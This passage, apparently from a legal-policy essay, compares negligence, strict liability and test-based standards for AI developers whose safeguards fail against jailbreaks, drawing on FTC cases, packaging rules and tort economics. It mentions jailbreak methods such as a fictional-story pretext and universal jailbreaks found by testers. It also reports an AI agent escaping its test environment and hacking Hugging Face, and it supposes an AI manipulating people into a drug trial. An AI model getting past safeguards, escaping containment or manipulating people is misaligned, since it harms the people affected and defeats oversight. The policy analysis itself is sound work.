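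Wyndham replied that nobody had told it which precautions the law required. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument. Judge Ambro wrote that businesses were not entitled to know the requirements with "ascertainable certainty". It was enough that they could foresee that a court might find their security inadequate after weighing the probability and size of the harm against the cost of stronger protection. This test is close to the Hand formula, and Ambro accepted that it would leave some borderline cases unclear.

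Wyndham's case was not borderline on the facts alleged, because the FTC accused it of having no firewalls at critical points in its network, rather than weak ones. Ambro also thought that the company should have realized, after the second attack at the latest, that a court might find against it. A developer that leaves out a standard defense against known jailbreaks would be in a similar position.

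Repeated failures hurt a company's legal defense less if the company fixes each one and the next attack uses a new method. Wyndham's hackers used similar methods each time. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI reported in GPT-5.6, but a court would still ask why testers kept finding others.

Wyndham settled later that year, so the case did not establish how much security was enough. Most of the FTC's data-security cases end in settlements, which slows the development of a flexible standard. Ambro agreed with Wyndham that earlier settlements, in which companies admitted no liability, were of little use in determining what the law specifically required. He found the FTC's published complaints and its 2007 guide for businesses more helpful. An AI developer could learn from similar documents only if regulators described the failed safeguards in enough detail.

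### An order too vague to enforce

LabMD was a small laboratory that tested for cancer. Someone, probably the billing manager, installed the music-sharing program LimeWire on the manager's computer against company policy, and other LimeWire users could then download a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security company, found the file, tried to sell LabMD its services, and later arranged for the FTC to receive a copy.

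In 2016 the FTC found LabMD's security unreasonable and issued an order, lasting at least 20 years, that required the company to maintain a program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The Eleventh Circuit struck down the order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). The judges assumed, without deciding, that careless data security could be an unfair practice, but they objected that the order set an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

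The Eleventh Circuit judges imagined the FTC accusing LabMD of breaking the order because LabMD lacked some precaution, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program doesn't need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. The judge can't tell from the order who is right. If the judge adds x to the order and the FTC then demands y, and later z, the court ends up managing the company's security.

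Juries in negligence cases routinely choose between such experts. But a company that disobeyed the FTC's order risked penalties of up to $41,484 per violation, or per day of a continuing one, and the court thought it unfair to punish anyone for disobeying a command they couldn't understand. In a contempt hearing, the FTC would also have to prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil suit. *LabMD* is therefore a strong precedent against a federal order that merely tells a developer to make its safeguards reasonable, but a weak one against holding the developer liable for unreasonable safeguards.

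The *Raine* family's requests would fare better under this reasoning because they name particular features, such as age checks and a function that ends conversations about self-harm. The case is in California state court, which doesn't have to follow *LabMD*, but a judge there would also need to know what conduct an injunction required.

The FTC changed its orders the next year. In *New and improved FTC data security orders*, Smith (2020), then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, described seven orders from 2019. They still required a comprehensive security program but added specific safeguards to address the failures in each case, such as encryption, access controls, yearly staff training and a system for installing software updates. They also required outside assessors to identify the evidence for their conclusions and a senior officer to certify compliance every year.

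The law firm Fenwick's summary, *FTC Toughening Stance on Data Security*, adds that assessors had to judge how effectively a company had implemented its program and identify any weaknesses. These assessors had more to do than an Illinois auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own framework.

Sperry (2020), in *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go*, argued that the changes addressed only a small part of the vagueness in the FTC's approach. He has a point, because a specific order sets out what one company must do after a failure, and other companies have to guess whether they need the same precautions. *LabMD* also made enforcement harder, according to *Policing Cyberspace*, a law review comment.

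The evidence that these orders protect people is much weaker than the evidence that bottle caps do. Smith cites a study that found breaches about 35% less likely at firms whose top management included an information technology executive. The study was published years before the new orders and shows only an association between management and breaches.

### Known weaknesses under the Cyber Resilience Act

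The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, falls between these two approaches. Its main duties apply from December 2027. Based on an assessment of a product's risks, the manufacturer must ensure that the product has no "known exploitable vulnerabilities" when it goes on the market. The act doesn't set a level of resistance to attack that products must reach, but if the manufacturer knows of a vulnerability that attackers could use in practice, it generally can't sell the product, even if it tried hard to fix the problem.

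The act also requires regular security testing and fixes for vulnerabilities during a support period after sale. It mainly covers attacks on a product's owner or on other systems, so it may not support claims about users who jailbreak their own chatbot. It also mostly excludes services that people use only through a web browser.

A similar rule for jailbreaks would probably have stopped a developer from releasing a model while a universal jailbreak reported by its testers still worked. How the rule would have applied to GPT-5.6 is less clear, because AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like the ones OpenAI had worked to block. If "known" covered only particular prompts, OpenAI could comply by blocking each of them. If it covered the underlying weakness, OpenAI might have to delay the release until it had a more general defense. Regulators would also have to decide whether a jailbreak was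 exploitable in practice if testers had found it using inside information that criminals lack.

### Children and jailbreakers

A four-year-old today is about as strong and patient as one in 1973, so a cap that resisted children then should resist them now. Children also have few ways to share what they learn, so if 1,000 children each have a 0.5% chance of opening a bottle, only about five will succeed.

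Suppose instead that 1,000 people attack an AI model, each with an independent 0.5% chance of finding a jailbreak, and that anyone who finds one posts it online. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

All 1,000 can then use the jailbreak until the developer blocks it. Unlike a bottle maker, though, the developer of a hosted model can repair every copy at once.

For the same reason, a pass mark taken from child-resistant packaging would mean little for AI. GPT-6 Astra's results on SecureBio's biology requests would clear marks of 80% for refusing harmful requests and 90% for allowing harmless ones. A child who opens a bottle endangers one household, but a single answer about a biological weapon could endanger thousands of people. Regulators could also check the packaging rule against counts of poisoned children, whereas catastrophic misuse of AI is too rare to guide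 changes to a pass mark.

A fixed list of attack prompts would quickly become outdated, because developers could train their models on the list and attackers would use other prompts. The packaging test partly avoids this problem. It specifies who tries to open the package, for how long and with what help, but lets the children choose their methods. A jailbreak test could similarly give a team of experts 40 hours and access to all published techniques, and let them choose the prompts.

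Such a test would still need frequent revision because the experts' tools improve. The CPSC proposed changing its test in October 1990 and issued the final rule in July 1995. AI safeguards change much faster, as AISI found when it compared the biology safeguards of two models released six months apart. A regulator that took as long as the CPSC to revise its test would be measuring outdated attacks and safeguards.

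A measured test is most suitable when the dangerous help is easy to define, few innocent people need it, and the attacks belong to known classes with known defenses. Help with biological weapons comes closest to meeting these conditions. FAR.AI has also shown that one toolkit can attack several companies' models under identical conditions. A regulator could therefore at least require every developer to withstand familiar, low-effort attacks, though passing would show only that the model had reached that minimum.

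A flexible standard is better for new attacks, and for cybersecurity requests that could equally come from a criminal or from someone defending a hospital's computers. It can also cover what a developer does outside the test. Having a panel of experts attack a model for 40 hours would not reveal whether the company lets banned users open new accounts, or whether anyone reads the messages its monitors flag.

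## How each standard changes what developers build

In the invented negligence example, a developer adds a second filter for $20 million a year, which leaves a 0.8% yearly chance of $2 billion in harm. Negligence law allows the developer to leave out a further layer that costs $30 million, because the layer would prevent only $10 million of expected harm. Suppose its researchers then find a way to run that layer for $8 million. Society gains from the discovery, but whether the developer gains depends on the legal standard.

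Under negligence law, a court that applied the Hand formula perfectly would require the layer, because it now costs less than the harm it prevents. The developer's yearly cost would rise from $20 million to $28 million. Under strict liability, the developer was already paying for any harm that got past its safeguards, so adding the layer lowers its yearly cost from $36 million ($20 million for safeguards and $16 million in expected damages) to $34 million ($28 million for safeguards and $6 million in expected damages).

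The effect of a performance standard depends on where the regulator sets it. The table assumes that a developer owes no damages if it stays within a fixed limit on yearly risk.

| Legal standard | Yearly cost before the research | Yearly cost after it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, applied perfectly | $20 million | $28 million |
| Strict liability | $36 million | $34 million |
| Fixed limit of 0.8% | $20 million | $20 million |
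| Fixed limit of 0.3% | $50 million | $28 million |

The developer gains the most from the research under the 0.3% limit. But until the research succeeds, the limit requires the developer to spend $30 million a year to prevent $10 million of harm.

Negligence law discourages only safety research that makes an optional safeguard cheap enough to become compulsory. Developers still gain from research that makes their existing safeguards cheaper. If researchers cut the cost of the second filter from $20 million to $12 million, the developer saves $8 million a year under either negligence or strict liability. A company might therefore look for cheaper ways to run its existing filters rather than for better defenses.

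Economists have found similar effects in more general models. *Innovative Negligence Rules* (Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni, 2013) recommends strict liability where the party causing the risk could adopt safer technology. If courts use negligence instead, the paper recommends a standard based mainly on the safety achieved rather than the money spent, so that whoever pays for an innovation keeps the benefit. *Innovation in Risky Industries under Liability Law* (Jacob, 2015) also found that strict liability generally did better than negligence when research could reduce both risk and the cost of precautions.

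Endres and Friehe show in *Strategic R&D Investment Under Liability Law* that the incentive to do research under negligence depends partly on when the standard is set and whether it differs between firms. A court sets the standard after an injury, so it can take the developer's own discovery into account. If a regulator instead fixed the standard for five years, the developer could keep any savings from its research until the next revision.

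### Why developers might do the research anyway

A developer gains little by avoiding research into cheaper safeguards if a rival or a university is likely to make the same discovery. Once a cheaper safeguard exists, courts can expect every developer to have it, and a company that did not invent it may have to pay the inventor to use it.

The inventor could also recover some of its costs by selling the method. A rival in the same position would have to adopt the layer if running it and paying the inventor together cost less than $10 million a year. So the inventor could charge each rival almost $2 million, but it would need more than four such customers to recover the extra $8 million it now spends, which is a lot in an industry with so few leading developers.

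Reputation gives the largest companies a stronger motive. The layer costs $8 million and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster by half a percentage point, so it pays for itself if a disaster would cost the developer more than $1.6 billion in lost business. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from a lawsuit deters companies more than the money they might lose. He adds that negligence suits tend to expose more about a company's conduct than strict liability suits do, because the claimant has to prove fault.

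Courts also make mistakes. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of tort law, explains that companies may take more care than the law requires in case a court underestimates the care they took. In this example, though, even if the layer removed all risk of a mistaken verdict, the research would pay for itself only if courts would otherwise have wrongly blamed the developer more than half the time.

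Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that when courts rely on custom, they penalize innovators and reward companies that copy conventional technology. If a developer replaces the industry's usual filter with a new kind of monitor and the monitor fails, the developer has to persuade a jury that its invention was reasonable, while a rival that kept the usual filter can show that other companies use it too. The developer could run both systems, but it would have to pay for both.

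Strict liability does not fully solve the research problem either, because a company still ignores the benefits its discoveries bring to other firms. *It's All in the Mix!* (Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen, 2014) uses a model of pollution to show that a research subsidy can correct this. When the regulator did not know each firm's research costs, a negligence rule that set standards for both pollution and technology did better than strict liability under modest conditions. An equivalent rule for AI might require both a measured level of resistance to jailbreaks and a particular type of defense. Weil, who favors strict liability, also accepts that companies will do too little safety research under it, and suggests prizes, government subsidies and philanthropy.

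### Care that courts cannot see

Shavell's basic model explains why the choice between negligence and strict liability often matters less than people expect. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm an accident would cause. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

x + p(x)h.

Under strict liability, the developer pays both parts of this sum, so it chooses the best level. Under negligence, courts require that level, and the developer complies because falling short would cost it more. In the original example, under either rule, the developer installs the second filter and leaves out the $30 million layer.

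Negligence gives a careless company a stronger reason to reach the required level of care than strict liability does. A developer with only one filter faces expected damages of $40 million a year under either rule. Adding the second filter saves it $20 million under negligence, because it no longer owes any damages, but only $4 million under strict liability. Beyond the required level, negligence gives the company almost no legal reason to improve, while strict liability still rewards improvements that cost less than the harm they prevent.

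Strict liability also rewards precautions that a court would never notice. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under negligence law, the firm might keep the crane because a victim would struggle to prove that the firm clearly needed a new one. Under strict liability, it might replace the crane to avoid paying for accidents.

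Many precautions against misuse are hard for outsiders to judge. A court can tell whether a company bought a filter and recorded that someone reviewed a flagged account. It will have more trouble judging whether the reviewer read the messages carefully or whether the company's testers gave up too soon. This difficulty is a strong argument for strict liability if AISI is right that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources developers put into them.

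Strict liability gives developers too little reason to count what users lose when a filter blocks harmless requests. A second filter might cost $20 million a year, prevent $24 million in harm, and deprive users of $5 million in useful answers. Negligence law lets the developer leave it out, because the combined cost of $25 million exceeds the harm prevented. Under strict liability, a developer that loses only $1 million in revenue from the refusals would still install the filter, because it would give up $21 million to avoid $24 million in damages.

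### Whether to release the model at all

The two standards may lead a developer to build the same filters but make different decisions about releasing the model. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two liability rules by the incentives they give people to reduce accident losses. In a later survey, Shavell credits this early work with showing that negligence can produce the right amount of care but too much of a dangerous activity. Under negligence, a careful company does not pay for the harm that remains, so it has no financial reason to consider that harm when deciding how much of the activity to do.

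Suppose the model would earn the developer $30 million a year before the cost of the second filter and any damages. Under negligence, the developer spends $20 million on the filter, keeps $10 million, and releases the model. Under strict liability, the developer's total cost is $36 million, so it withholds the model. If the $30 million is the model's full value to society, withholding it is the right decision.

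But many people may benefit from the model without paying for it. If it is worth a further $50 million a year to its users and others, society loses $44 million a year when the developer withholds it. Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly for this reason. His example is an open-weight model that helps some criminals attack computers but helps many more people defend them.

Weil replies that if the benefits of faster AI development outweigh its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm, through higher prices if necessary. Whether this holds depends on how much of a model's value its developer can charge for. The argument works well for an expensive hacking tool that a few security firms buy, but less well for a free chatbot or an open-weight model that anyone can download.

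A performance standard can also lead a developer to withhold a model, since a developer that cannot pass the test has to wait or remove the dangerous ability. Once the developer passes, the standard gives it no reason to improve the safeguards further. A process standard gives a developer little legal reason to withhold a model or improve a weak filter, though it may do both to avoid publishing a bad result.

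The legal standard also affects victims' own precautions. If a developer had to pay for every attack on a hospital's computers, the hospital would have less reason to install security updates. Shavell's usual answer is to let the developer raise the victim's carelessness as a defense. Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni go further and recommend a negligence standard where victims could adopt safer technology. On that reasoning, the case for strict liability is stronger for biological attacks, which most victims can do little to prevent, than for attacks on companies with their own security staff.

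### Companies too small to pay

These calculations assume that the developer can pay for the harm in full. If a developer has only $1.2 billion available for claims, the second filter cuts its expected payments under strict liability from $24 million a year to $9.6 million. The $14.4 million saving is less than the filter's $20 million cost, so the developer leaves it out. Under negligence, installing the filter eliminates the full $24 million in expected payments, so the developer installs it. Neither rule would persuade a developer with less than $1 billion to install the filter.

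Ramakrishnan applies the same reasoning to much larger disasters. A developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that creates a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that creates a 1% chance of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can cite this possibility when arguing for better safeguards. The argument is sound, but the incentive is weak if executives think any jury would blame them after a trillion-dollar disaster.

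Insurance could help if insurers can tell good safeguards from bad ones. Shavell explains that an insurer that can observe its customers' precautions will charge careful customers less, so insured companies still have a reason to take care. An insurer could run a toolkit like FAR.AI's against each model and base its premiums partly on the results. If the insurer cannot judge the safeguards, a fully insured developer has little financial reason to improve them.

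Companies that cannot pay for a disaster also tend to buy too little insurance. A developer with $500 million and a single filter would pay about $40 million a year for full cover against the 2% chance of $2 billion in harm. Without insurance, its expected loss is $10 million, because the victims bear the rest. A law could require it to buy full cover, but Shavell warns that this weakens the incentive to take precautions if insurers cannot observe them.

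Some insurers have begun to avoid these risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion may lead a business that builds on someone else's model to demand that the developer improve its safeguards or promise to cover the business's losses. But a well-designed policy could give the developer a discount for a stronger filter, which an exclusion does not.

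### Testing that creates evidence

In the version of the example where testers find a jailbreak that beats both filters, the $30 million layer cuts the yearly chance of harm from 3% to 1%. Under strict liability, adding the layer lowers the developer's total cost from $80 million to $70 million a year, so the test is worth up to $10 million a year. Under negligence, the test raises the developer's cost from $20 million to $50 million. But if a court would blame the developer for not testing, skipping the test would bring its cost to $80 million, so it would do better to run the test.

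Much therefore depends on how readily juries consider it careless to skip a test. Ramakrishnan thinks the danger is serious, because makers of many other dangerous products test them partly to satisfy regulators, while AI developers face no comparable regulation.

He considers strict liability only a partial solution because punitive damages would still depend on what a company knew. It could also make some behavior worse. When a developer releases a model's parameters, victims lack the usage logs that could connect the model to an attack. Under negligence, a jury might hold that risky release against the developer, but strict liability doesn't penalize the decision itself.

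Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about documentation. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and help it get insurance. This gives careful companies a good reason to keep records, but it is less reassuring for a company whose records would show that it ignored its testers. The research also comes from an industry that is already strictly regulated.

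Mandatory testing is a better answer because it leaves a company less opportunity to avoid unwelcome results. Signatories of the EU's code have accepted such testing.

### Repairs that look like admissions

A developer might also hesitate to fix a jailbreak if the victims' lawyers could use the fix to argue that the old safeguard was defective. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, note that lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit.

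Rule 407 reduces this problem, because it generally stops claimants in federal court from using later repairs to prove negligence or a defect. But it applies only to measures taken after the injury, so it covers a filter added in March if the injury happened in February, but not if it happened in April. Many courts also distinguish the repair from the investigation that led to it, and may admit a report explaining why the old filter failed.

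California's state courts give developers less protection from having later safety changes used as evidence against them. The state has a similar rule for negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974) its highest court held that the rule does not apply to strict product liability. The court doubted that a mass producer would leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence from one claimant. The Raines, who are suing OpenAI for both negligence and strict product liability, could therefore try to use its later changes as evidence in their product liability claims.

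That reasoning is even stronger for a hosted model. A public jailbreak can reach thousands of users in a day, and a developer that knowingly leaves it unfixed risks punitive damages. The rules on evidence may affect how a company describes a repair in its emails, but they are a poor reason not to make the repair.

### Promises and voluntary protections

California's SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise little in their safety frameworks, but its penalty of at most $1 million per violation should have only a modest effect on a company with billions in revenue. The greater risk may be a negligence or deception suit in which a broken promise is evidence.

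In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and kept its existing safety policy voluntary. This lets the company set ambitious goals without making each one enforceable under the statute. It also means the public cannot assume that everything in a company's safety policy is legally binding.

Modest promises also have drawbacks, since a jury can treat a weak framework as evidence of a careless attitude. A legislature could reduce the problem by setting a minimum that every framework must meet.

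Liability could also discourage voluntary safeguards. If a developer starts scanning conversations for signs of violence, a victim might sue it for doing so badly, under the doctrine of negligent undertaking. Online services faced a similar problem in 1995, when a New York court treated Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy screened what its users wrote. Congress passed Section 230 the next year, largely so that companies would not have to choose between screening posts and avoiding liability.

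The danger is smaller for AI developers than that history suggests, because a system that misses a threat normally leaves the victim no worse off than having no system, unless someone relied on it. The doctrine therefore discourages developers from exaggerating their protections more than it discourages them from building them. Omitting a cheap safeguard can also be negligent.

### Evidence from medicine, cars and AI companies

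The best evidence on how companies respond to liability comes from medicine. Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending major lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Rivals making the same type of device also slowed down, though less. New applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, and the companies did not file fewer patents.

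Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones. To support their findings on new products, the economists used two changes that affected how often people sued. One was a 2008 Supreme Court decision that protected some approved devices from state lawsuits. This evidence makes it more likely that the lawsuits caused the slowdown in new products. However, medical devices take years to develop and need official approval, while an AI developer can change a filter in days.

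Other studies suggest that whether liability encourages or discourages innovation depends on who bears it. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that companies and inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited the liability of healthcare providers. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits may be less willing to pay for safer equipment. By contrast, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), they found that a surge in liability risk for suppliers of implant materials sharply reduced innovation in implants. An AI developer that fears liability might similarly stop serving medical or security start-ups instead of building better safeguards for them.

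Bad publicity can change products too. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo found that safety patents and new products both increased after the press reported in late 2009 that CT scanners had given patients too much radiation. According to VoxEU, safety patenting rose by more than 100% relative to other patenting for such devices. This supports the idea that reputation can drive safety research, whatever the legal standard.

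Research on self-driving cars is less helpful because it relies mainly on models with conflicting results. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020) calibrated a model to the US car market and found that strict liability could make cars safer in the long run but reduced early investment in safety, which negligence encouraged. De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021), in *Car accidents in the age of robots*, concluded that strict liability led to more efficient research. These findings depend on the models' assumptions and don't show how developers actually behave.

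AI companies have changed their products after lawsuits, but it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits caused the changes. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued and asked for them. Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters that November, after Garcia and other families had sued. Both companies also faced bad publicity, a federal inquiry into chatbots and new state legislation. Their changes protect vulnerable users and are little evidence of whether lawsuits improve resistance to skilled jailbreakers.

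Fear of lawsuits has not stopped all damaging disclosures. OpenAI was already facing many suits when it disclosed that AISI had repeatedly jailbroken GPT-5.6. It may have done so to satisfy regulators or keep customers' trust, and nobody outside the company knows what it left out.

The clearest link between government action and a stronger misuse safeguard comes from export controls rather than negligence or strict liability. After the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic added a new classifier before restoring the model. This shows how quickly a company can respond when it cannot sell its model, but it is a single case.

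## Proposals to move the standard

In the United States, someone injured when an AI safeguard fails usually has to prove that the developer was careless, and the best evidence is in the developer's files. Some scholars would keep that requirement but make it easier to meet. Others would abolish it for the worst harms, or let developers avoid negligence suits by passing an inspection.

### When misbehavior would imply fault

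Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to the alternatives but accepts that carelessness is expensive to prove. Few people outside the leading companies know enough about their models to testify, and many who do probably own shares in those companies or rely on them for access. He therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine, under which a claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without other evidence of breach. The jury could still side with the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

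The idea comes from a rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passerby, a jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless, because barrels rarely fall out of windows otherwise. Ramakrishnan suggests two tests for an equivalent AI failure: the model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person had done it, or it violated a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. A chatbot that urges a child to commit suicide meets both tests.

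The doctrine fits jailbreaks less well. It works only if careless developers' models misbehave much more often than careful developers' models do. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and let c be the chance of some failure in a careless developer's model and d the chance in a careful developer's model. When the failure happens, the chance that the developer was careless is

c / (c + d).

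Suppose a jury starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a developer was careless. If careless developers' models encourage suicide ten times as often as careful developers' models, learning that the developer's model encouraged a suicide raises that chance to 10/11, or about 91%. If a skilled attacker can break every careless developer's model and 90% of careful developers' models, learning of a successful attack raises it only to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by late 2025.

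The success of an easy jailbreak is stronger evidence of carelessness than the success of an expert attack. If claiming to write a story defeats 80% of careless developers' models and 10% of careful developers' models, a model defeated this way has an 89% chance of coming from a careless developer. Courts could therefore apply the doctrine to simple, familiar tricks and require ordinary proof for expert attacks. Ramakrishnan's second test suits this approach better than his first. A person who believes a false story and answers a question usually commits no crime, but parents may clearly expect a chatbot to withstand that trick.

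One objection is that claimants who can rely on a malfunction have less reason to investigate, so the public learns less about how companies manage risk. Ramakrishnan replies that it would be unfair to make people with strong claims bear extra costs for the public's benefit. These claimants would also still have reason to look for evidence of serious wrongdoing, because it could bring punitive damages.

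Ramakrishnan would also widen the duty of care. Negligence law gives little protection against purely financial loss, so if an AI sales agent cheats someone out of their savings, the victim may have no claim, however careless the developer was. He wants developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be fraud or another intentional wrong if a person did it. He cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim that an investment bank had negligently supervised an employee who defrauded outsiders.

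A general duty to prevent fraud would go too far, because a programming teacher might then be liable for a former pupil's crimes. Ramakrishnan limits the duty to the agent's own misconduct. That limit excludes many financial victims of jailbreaks. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to draft scam emails, the criminal commits the fraud. The victim has a better argument if the agent itself talked them into paying.

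### Strict liability for frontier AI

Weil would have courts apply strict liability, which doesn't require proof of breach, by treating the training and release of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe. A developer could follow every best practice and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. If the developer had to pay for the damage anyway, it would have a reason to wait for better safeguards. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also favors strict liability, partly because AI's creators admit that they don't know what their technology can do.

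In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) applies the argument to the OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had run the test with few safeguards. The company took nearly a week to realize it was responsible, and later disclosed breaches of several other services.

Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to physical injury and property damage, so stolen data may not qualify. Ramakrishnan notes that under the Restatement (Third), an activity in common usage cannot be abnormally dangerous, and he expects more companies to build models with dangerous abilities. He adds that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a suit against a gun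 maker, Oregon's highest court required the danger to come from the activity itself.

This last obstacle matters more for jailbreaks than for the accident Porcaro describes. In that accident, OpenAI was running its own test, much as a blasting company sets off its own dynamite, whereas a jailbreaker misuses a model that someone else supplied. Porcaro responds to the argument that the user is mainly to blame by proposing to hold the hosting company and the user jointly liable, so that the victim could collect from whichever of them had money.

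A legislature could ignore the doctrinal obstacles, but strict liability would still give developers too little reason to consider the useful answers users would lose. In Ramakrishnan's example, a user asks about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. The developer earns little from answering but would be liable for any misuse, so it may block the question.

Weil would correct this by subsidizing beneficial AI development. But a general grant would not help, because the developer could take the money and still block useful answers. Only a subsidy tied to those answers would change its decision, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could run one. His objection is strong for everyday information but weaker for biological weapons, since few innocent people need help with them.

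A rule limited to especially dangerous abilities would therefore be easier to defend. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability for all AI harms, and Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that different harms call for different rules. Ramakrishnan still thinks it would be hard to tell which abilities qualify. The ability to carry out a major cyberattack alone may be abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether the ability to find flaws in complicated code, or in simple code, is too. He thinks courts could decide only by weighing risks and benefits, as they already do in negligence cases.

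### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages after smaller incidents that could easily have been much worse, because ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The developer would pay for their injuries and for the risk that a similar system might cause a catastrophe.

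Let H be the harm from a catastrophe, N the number of near misses for each catastrophe, and M the most that a developer and its insurers could pay in one case. To charge the developer for the full risk, a court would add H/N to the damages for each near miss. This works only if H/N is no more than M, which means that

H ≤ N × M.

If M is $10 billion and there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover catastrophes of up to $10 trillion. With only ten near misses, the limit falls to $100 billion. Weil acknowledges that if near misses are rare, regulators may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs. He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, and that would raise M.

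The same method could apply to misuse. If a criminal used a jailbroken model to make a pathogen that infected three people, the court would also make the developer pay for the epidemic that might have followed. But the court would have to estimate the chance and cost of an epidemic that never happened, and experts' estimates could vary enormously.

Such awards might also be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the court upheld a much larger multiple, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused far more harm than it did. TXO had acted in bad faith, however, and courts normally reserve punitive damages for conduct that is at least reckless. A careful developer would not owe punitive damages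 unless courts or legislatures relaxed that requirement.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted two bills for state legislatures. One, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (July 2026), would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable if their models caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's summary of the bill, argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the companies hold the evidence.

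The bill counts all deaths caused by one developer's models over any 12 months toward the 100-death threshold, so it could cover a series of suicides as well as a single attack. If a company's models caused 100 suicides in a year, each family could sue without proving fault, but if they caused 99, none could do so. Each family might therefore have to prove that the models caused the other deaths too.

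The bill prevents a developer from arguing that its model acted autonomously, but has no similar rule for criminal misuse by a user. A developer could still argue that a terrorist, not its model, caused the harm. If the developer lost, it could seek contribution under the bill only from other developers, though the terrorist would remain liable under other laws.

The bill would make developers of open-weight models strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes during the five years after release, including those caused by altered copies. A developer would be liable even if someone else had removed the model's refusals. The bill does not require insurance, although it covers the disasters that developers are least likely to be able to pay for.

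The Future of Life Institute's other bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, addresses less extreme harms. It would make every frontier model a product and treat harmful outputs as part of that product. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether its safeguards were "reasonably robust against foreseeable circumvention, jailbreaking, prompt injection" and the removal of safety training. The bill combines the two standards, requiring robustness but only to a reasonable degree. It leaves courts to decide how many hours or dollars of attack the safeguards must withstand.

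A developer could not win merely by showing that its safeguards were state of the art. It would have to keep its test results and other safety records for at least six years. If those records were missing, the court could assume they would have hurt its defense.

The bill would also reverse much of New York's *Robinson* rule. A developer could blame a later alteration only by proving that the change was not reasonably foreseeable and had caused the harm. This defense would not cover any change that the developer knew, or should have known, its release would make possible. If a company published a model and someone trained away its refusals, the company would therefore remain responsible as the manufacturer, though the victim would still have to prove that the model was defective.

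This could make it very risky to release an open-weight model, because current safeguards do not survive retraining. The policy researcher Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that any liability rule would in practice be close to strict liability for such models, since developers can always protect a closed model better. The institute's best answer is that the word "reasonably" could allow a court to accept weaker safeguards on a model that gives attackers little help. But a developer would not know beforehand whether the court would accept them.

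### Certification in exchange for protection

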